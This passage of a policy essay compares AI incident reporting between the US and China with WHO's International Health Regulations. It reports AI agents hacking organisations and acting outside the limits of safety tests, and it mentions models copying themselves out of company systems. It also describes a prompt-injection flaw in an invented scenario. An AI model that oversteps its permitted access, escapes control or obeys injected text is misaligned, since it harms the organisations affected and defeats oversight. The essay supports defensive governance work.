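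Few people have criticised the comparison with WHO in print. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) comes closest. It credits the IHR with requiring signals to be passed upwards by a deadline, which gives everyone the same information while the facts are still uncertain, but objects that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of an outbreak. A cyberattack may spill over into a laboratory's biosafety controls, psychological harm may build slowly, and a model may copy part of itself out of a company's systems, leaving officials unsure how much danger they face.

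But outbreaks look clear-cut mostly in hindsight. Focal Points did no better than chance on the events that experts would not have reported, and WHO heard about the Hondius before anyone knew the cause. The objection applies more to a fixed list than to questions that count an unknown cause as a reason to report, because no laboratory can test for "loss of control" as it can for smallpox.

The fourth IHR question, about travel and trade restrictions, needs replacing. Between rivals, a small AI failure is most likely to become a large problem if one side takes it for an attack, a danger the bilateral proposal also identifies. Officials could therefore ask whether the other government might mistake the event for a deliberate act. For a false tip that an American model sent to a Chinese police website, they would answer yes to that question and to the one about whether the event is unusual.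 Those two answers would be enough for a short message.

### The company as first witness

The first person to notice an outbreak is usually a doctor who did not cause it, whereas the first to notice an AI incident is often the company that built the system. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several cases from the summer of 2026. In July, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also hacked OpenAI itself. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have also acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

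Victims of such intrusions also have evidence, but they usually cannot tell whether a criminal, a foreign government or a test that went wrong was responsible. The company can often connect the intrusion to its model. The company corresponds to the hospital in the health system, and the government office it must tell corresponds to the Focal Point. Ortega would give companies 24 hours to notify that office, which could then coordinate containment.

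Most countries lack this domestic step. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign contributors, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information and may have missed undisclosed arrangements, but companies would not file many reports under a duty they did not know about.

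Weak domestic reporting is a serious objection to any international channel, because a government cannot pass on warnings it has not received. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, reply in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that building a channel takes time and that waiting for mature domestic systems may take too long. The health record supports their argument. The IHR's duty to notify took effect in 2007, but states had five years or more to build the ability to detect outbreaks.

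The developer is not always best placed to notice problems with its model. Once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot see what users do with their copies. Anyone can also examine the model, so an outside researcher may find a flaw before the developer does. Models with public weights are becoming more important, and many leading Chinese models are among them. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models.

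### What outsiders can find

Newspapers, doctors and ProMED gave WHO its first word of many outbreaks. AI has some similar sources. Security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, according to Gomez and colleagues. Auditors at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated stories from a Russian propaganda network a third of the time. Neither group needed the developers' cooperation, because both were testing something that anyone on the internet could reach.

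Outsiders cannot see a company's internal tests, so if an AI agent escapes from one and touches nothing outside the company, only the company's staff know. An employee who spoke up would be in the position of Jiang Yanyong, the surgeon who revealed that officials were undercounting SARS cases in Beijing.

Public databases of AI incidents also exist, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) concludes that they lack support from industry and government and often lack the details needed to learn from a failure. The paper compares reporting in nine American industries and recommends collecting reports from several kinds of people. In American aviation, for example, one study estimated that 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife reached the regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff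 supplied 7% of them and added detail to another 7%.

Outside sources can therefore report on AI, but no body can take their reports to a government and demand an answer, as WHO can for disease outbreaks. The United States and China could use their existing channel to put such questions to each other, but only as rivals.

### Checking a warning without a sample

To verify an outbreak, WHO first asks the government. If the pathogen leaves the country, laboratories elsewhere then test it. No sample left Irkutsk, so WHO had only Russia's account.

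The nearest AI equivalent of a pathogen sample is the model together with an example of what made it fail. If the weights are public, a laboratory in either country can download the model and repeat the failure, much as scientists in London and Beijing can test the same flu virus. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders can at best send it requests, and the developer can change the model between tests. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. If the failure happened in an internal test, the only evidence may be the company's own records.

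Even with access to the model, a laboratory that fails to reproduce a reported problem has learned little, because models give different answers to the same request. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, a laboratory that repeats the test 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. A useful warning would therefore give the exact version, the settings, the number of runs and the failure rate. Flu laboratories solved a similar problem by testing against the same reference viruses.

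The recipient can check some warnings without access to the model. If an American company warns that its agent is breaking into Chinese hospitals, the hospitals can look for the intruder on their own computers without relying on the company's explanation of how it happened. The most urgent warnings, about something already under way in the recipient's country, may therefore be the easiest to check, while warnings about what a model might do next are harder.

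Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the US-Chinese plans have no way to verify or enforce anything. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps rivals take to reduce secrecy and avoid accidental escalation, and compares them with those of the Cold War. By that standard, a communication line without verification can still be useful, because even an unproven statement that an intrusion was an accident gives the other side a reason to investigate before retaliating. But a government should be slow to follow instructions it cannot check, since sending hospitals a false warning with instructions to install a program would be an effective way to attack them.

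### When the warning helps an attacker

Health officials have faced the problem of sharing research whose details could be dangerous. In 2011, after two laboratories had made H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, an American advisory board asked Science and Nature to leave out the methods. But there was no workable system for giving the omitted details to the scientists who needed them to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, and both papers appeared that year.

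In an ordinary outbreak, a virus sequence helps far more people make tests and vaccines than it helps make weapons, because turning it into a weapon takes a laboratory, skill and time. By contrast, a line of text that makes an AI model obey an attacker works for anyone who can paste it. Sharing that text lets a defender confirm the flaw but also provides the means to exploit it, so making a warning easier to check also makes it easier for the recipient to use in an attack.

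Software companies have long faced this problem. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, privately told the American foundation behind Log4j, a tool used in a vast number of programs, about a flaw that let outsiders take over a computer by sending it a line of text. The internet company Cloudflare later found that attackers had been using the flaw since 1 December, nine days before it became public. Attacks surged after that. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not reporting the flaw to the ministry promptly.

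Each government has given the other reason to worry about where such details go. Microsoft's security report for 2022 suggested that China's rule on reporting flaws to the ministry probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more unpublished flaws. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, the tool leaked publicly in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it against computers without the fix, including many in British hospitals. An American company would fear arming Chinese hackers if it sent Beijing a working example, and a Chinese company would have the same fear about Washington.

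Security researchers can warn others about a flaw without sending a working attack by sharing a harmless demonstration. The sender replaces text that makes a model steal files, for example, with a version that makes it print a single word. The recipient can use this to confirm the flaw and write a filter. A skilled attacker could probably turn the harmless version into a dangerous one, so the method only delays misuse.

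A warning can also reveal how capable the sender's models are. When Chinese scientists shared H7N9, they revealed nothing about China's other laboratories. An American company that reports its model broke through a common security system without help also shows Beijing what the model can do. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to give neither side an unequal advantage and to carry only factual, technical information. That is possible when the warning only has to identify the computers at risk and how to protect them. It is much harder when the receiving laboratory also needs to know what in the training caused the behaviour, because that information is commercially valuable. Companies therefore seem likely to share what a model did more readily than why it did it.

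### Speed and the public alarm

WHO (2026) wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. That would be very fast for disease. At the rate infections doubled in China in January 2020, a day's delay adds about a fifth to the number of cases.

Computer attacks can spread much faster than that timetable allows. In January 2003, while SARS was spreading in Guangdong, a simple computer worm called Slammer, which used no AI, initially doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports experts' proposals for a hotline, limits on AI in nuclear systems, and human control over major cyberattacks. If there really are only minutes to act, the limits would help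 more than the hotline because they would already be in place when a crisis began.

Many AI dangers are slower. Anthropic needed two months to detect and report the false tip, and criminals may not notice a flaw in a model for a long time. For these cases the IHR's 24-hour notification deadline would be a large improvement, provided that the dangers are also discovered sooner.

The public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) has no good AI counterpart. No official can declare one, and a public alarm about an unfixed flaw helps attackers find it, whereas a virus cannot exploit a public announcement. A quiet alert to selected technical staff, followed by a public one when a fix exists, would suit AI better. This resembles the intermediate level that governments refused to add to the International Health Regulations (IHR), and Gomez and colleagues already include an "alert" below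 full escalation.

### What the sender gains

The rule for when a government reports an outbreak also applies to AI companies, and by that rule they have little reason to report flaws. A company that reports one risks losing customers, being sued and seeing its share price fall, and it gets little help in return. Much of the harm from staying silent falls on other people. Fines in California and the EU penalize concealment, but only if someone discovers it.

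Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment well. A voluntary system fails if people expect fines for what they disclose, so they suggest separate systems for the two purposes. To reduce this conflict, the EU's code of practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. This helps companies with regulators but doesn't change how customers react to a report.

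A government's likeliest reward for sharing a warning is a warning in return, which works as an incentive only if both sides expect to receive them. Elmgren and Koh worry that China could demand concessions for taking part, and argue that the best protection is for both sides to feel about equally exposed. They see signs of this in Washington's tighter oversight after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, and in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

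An easier way to begin, modeled on the influenza network, would be to exchange something routine that neither side loses by sharing. The two governments could run the same safety tests on the same public models and compare results. This would reveal no secrets, and their staff would get to know each other and learn each other's methods. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* likewise proposes coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. Routine exchange may not extend to dangerous cases, however, since sharing seasonal flu viruses did not guarantee samples of H7N9.

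### Relay body, direct channel or neither

Support for a relay body comes largely from groups that want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN-centred framework and counts the IHR and the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents among its models. The conference is based in Beijing, but a Cambridge researcher co-led the project. These groups' best argument is that AI systems are in use everywhere. Yang makes a related argument against using Cold War hotlines as a model, because nuclear weapons belong to a few states, stay in known places and are under a chain of command, which is not true of most sources of AI risk. In poorer countries, Chinese models now handle about two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic, so an alert that went only to Washington and Beijing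 would miss many of the people at risk.

The usual objection to a relay body for AI is political. The United States has just left WHO over its alleged deference to other governments, and it would probably distrust a new body that China had promoted. The relay body would also hold a list of unfixed AI flaws that intelligence services would want to steal, whereas WHO holds no comparable secret.

Supporters of a direct channel argue first that it would be fast and simple. Elmgren and Koh, who drew partly on public health, want it to be voluntary, narrow, civilian and regularly used. The existing military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China did not answer the leaders' hotline after the 1999 embassy bombing or the 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center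 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, and that the foreign ministry run China's end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Yang says that in September the line was little more than a connection between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

Others who favour direct contact put more weight on regular meetings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, in *Ahead of Beijing*, treat the loss of human control over AI as a shared concern for both countries. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification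 procedures and review incidents afterwards. The forum would include industry representatives, which partly answers the complaint that companies have no place in the channel.

Their model is a 1998 agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. It is a mixed precedent, because China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The meetings therefore stopped during a political crisis, when the two sides most needed them. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts to try to avoid this, though they concede that no US-Chinese channel is safe from politics.

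Laboratories in hostile states exchanged flu viruses for decades without trust between the two sides. But unlike the latest AI models, a flu virus gave neither side an advantage. Some people doubt that any channel will do much while the U.S.-China rivalry lasts. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that substance will come only after the two sides have built trust. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, take a middle view, arguing that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss.

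The two designs can be compatible. The bilateral proposal with the $200,000 limit would start with Washington and Beijing and later hand coordination to an international body.

### An invented warning, hour by hour

In this invented example, engineers at Calder, a Californian AI company, discover that a line of text hidden in a document makes their office assistant obey the document instead of its user. An attacker could use it to copy patient files. The line also works on a Chinese model with public weights that hospitals in several countries run on their own computers. It is realistic that the same text would work on both models, because Zou and colleagues (2023) found that text designed to break open models often worked on other companies' closed ones.

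Nobody has used the flaw yet. The timetable assumes that officials work through the weekend and that Calder may report to the relay body in Geneva without American permission.

| Hour | Time in Beijing | Direct channel | Relay body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday 02:00 | Calder finds the flaw | Calder finds the flaw |
| 12 | Saturday 14:00 | Calder tells CAISI | Calder tells the relay body |
| 18 | Saturday 20:00 | American agencies are discussing what to send | Staff confirm the flaw on a downloaded copy. They send Washington and Beijing a harmless test and ask for comments within 24 hours |
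| 20 | Saturday 22:00 | The State Department warns China's foreign ministry | The foreign ministry informs the Cyberspace Administration |
| 26 | Sunday 04:00 | The Cyberspace Administration asks for a way to test the claim | The Chinese developer publishes a filter |
| 30 | Sunday 08:00 | Washington sends a harmless test | |
| 36 | Sunday 14:00 | The Chinese developer publishes a filter | |
| 42 | Sunday 20:00 | | The deadline passes and the relay body alerts all members |

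Both routes can stall at Calder. For twelve hours, engineers repeat the test and lawyers ask whether the company has to tell anyone. Under California's law it probably does not, because no one has been hurt. Calder could fix its own product and say nothing. Ortega's rule would require it to tell the government within 24 hours, but only if the flaw weakened a claim in its national security case.

On the direct route, the next risk is in Washington. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and a flaw in a model that Chinese hospitals use would interest its spies. Eight hours is an optimistic estimate for that decision. The message then arrives in Beijing late on a Saturday night, when someone who understands it has to be on duty. The Chinese regulator cannot confirm the flaw without a test example, and Washington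 must decide whether to provide one. The missing example adds eight hours to this timetable. Including a harmless version in the first message would have avoided that delay.

The relay body reaches Beijing only slightly sooner, but its warning includes a test. If Calder needed American clearance first, that would add eight hours and remove most of the advantage. The relay's staff could test the flaw only because the Chinese model's weights are public. With a closed model, they would have had to take Calder's word or ask its competitor, which might deny the flaw.

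The relay has other weak points at later stages. Beijing might object to an alert that names a Chinese product, just as governments have objected to alerts about their outbreaks. The alert may also leak after it goes out. If each of 100 member governments had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

Releasing the filter also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the developer fixed, and hospitals that run downloaded copies are protected only once they install the filter. On the direct route, a hospital in Brazil hears nothing from either government unless one chooses to tell it. On the relay route, its own government tells it 16 hours after the filter appears, because the relay body is still waiting for comments when the filter is released. A rule that ended the consultation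 as soon as a fix was public would remove that delay.
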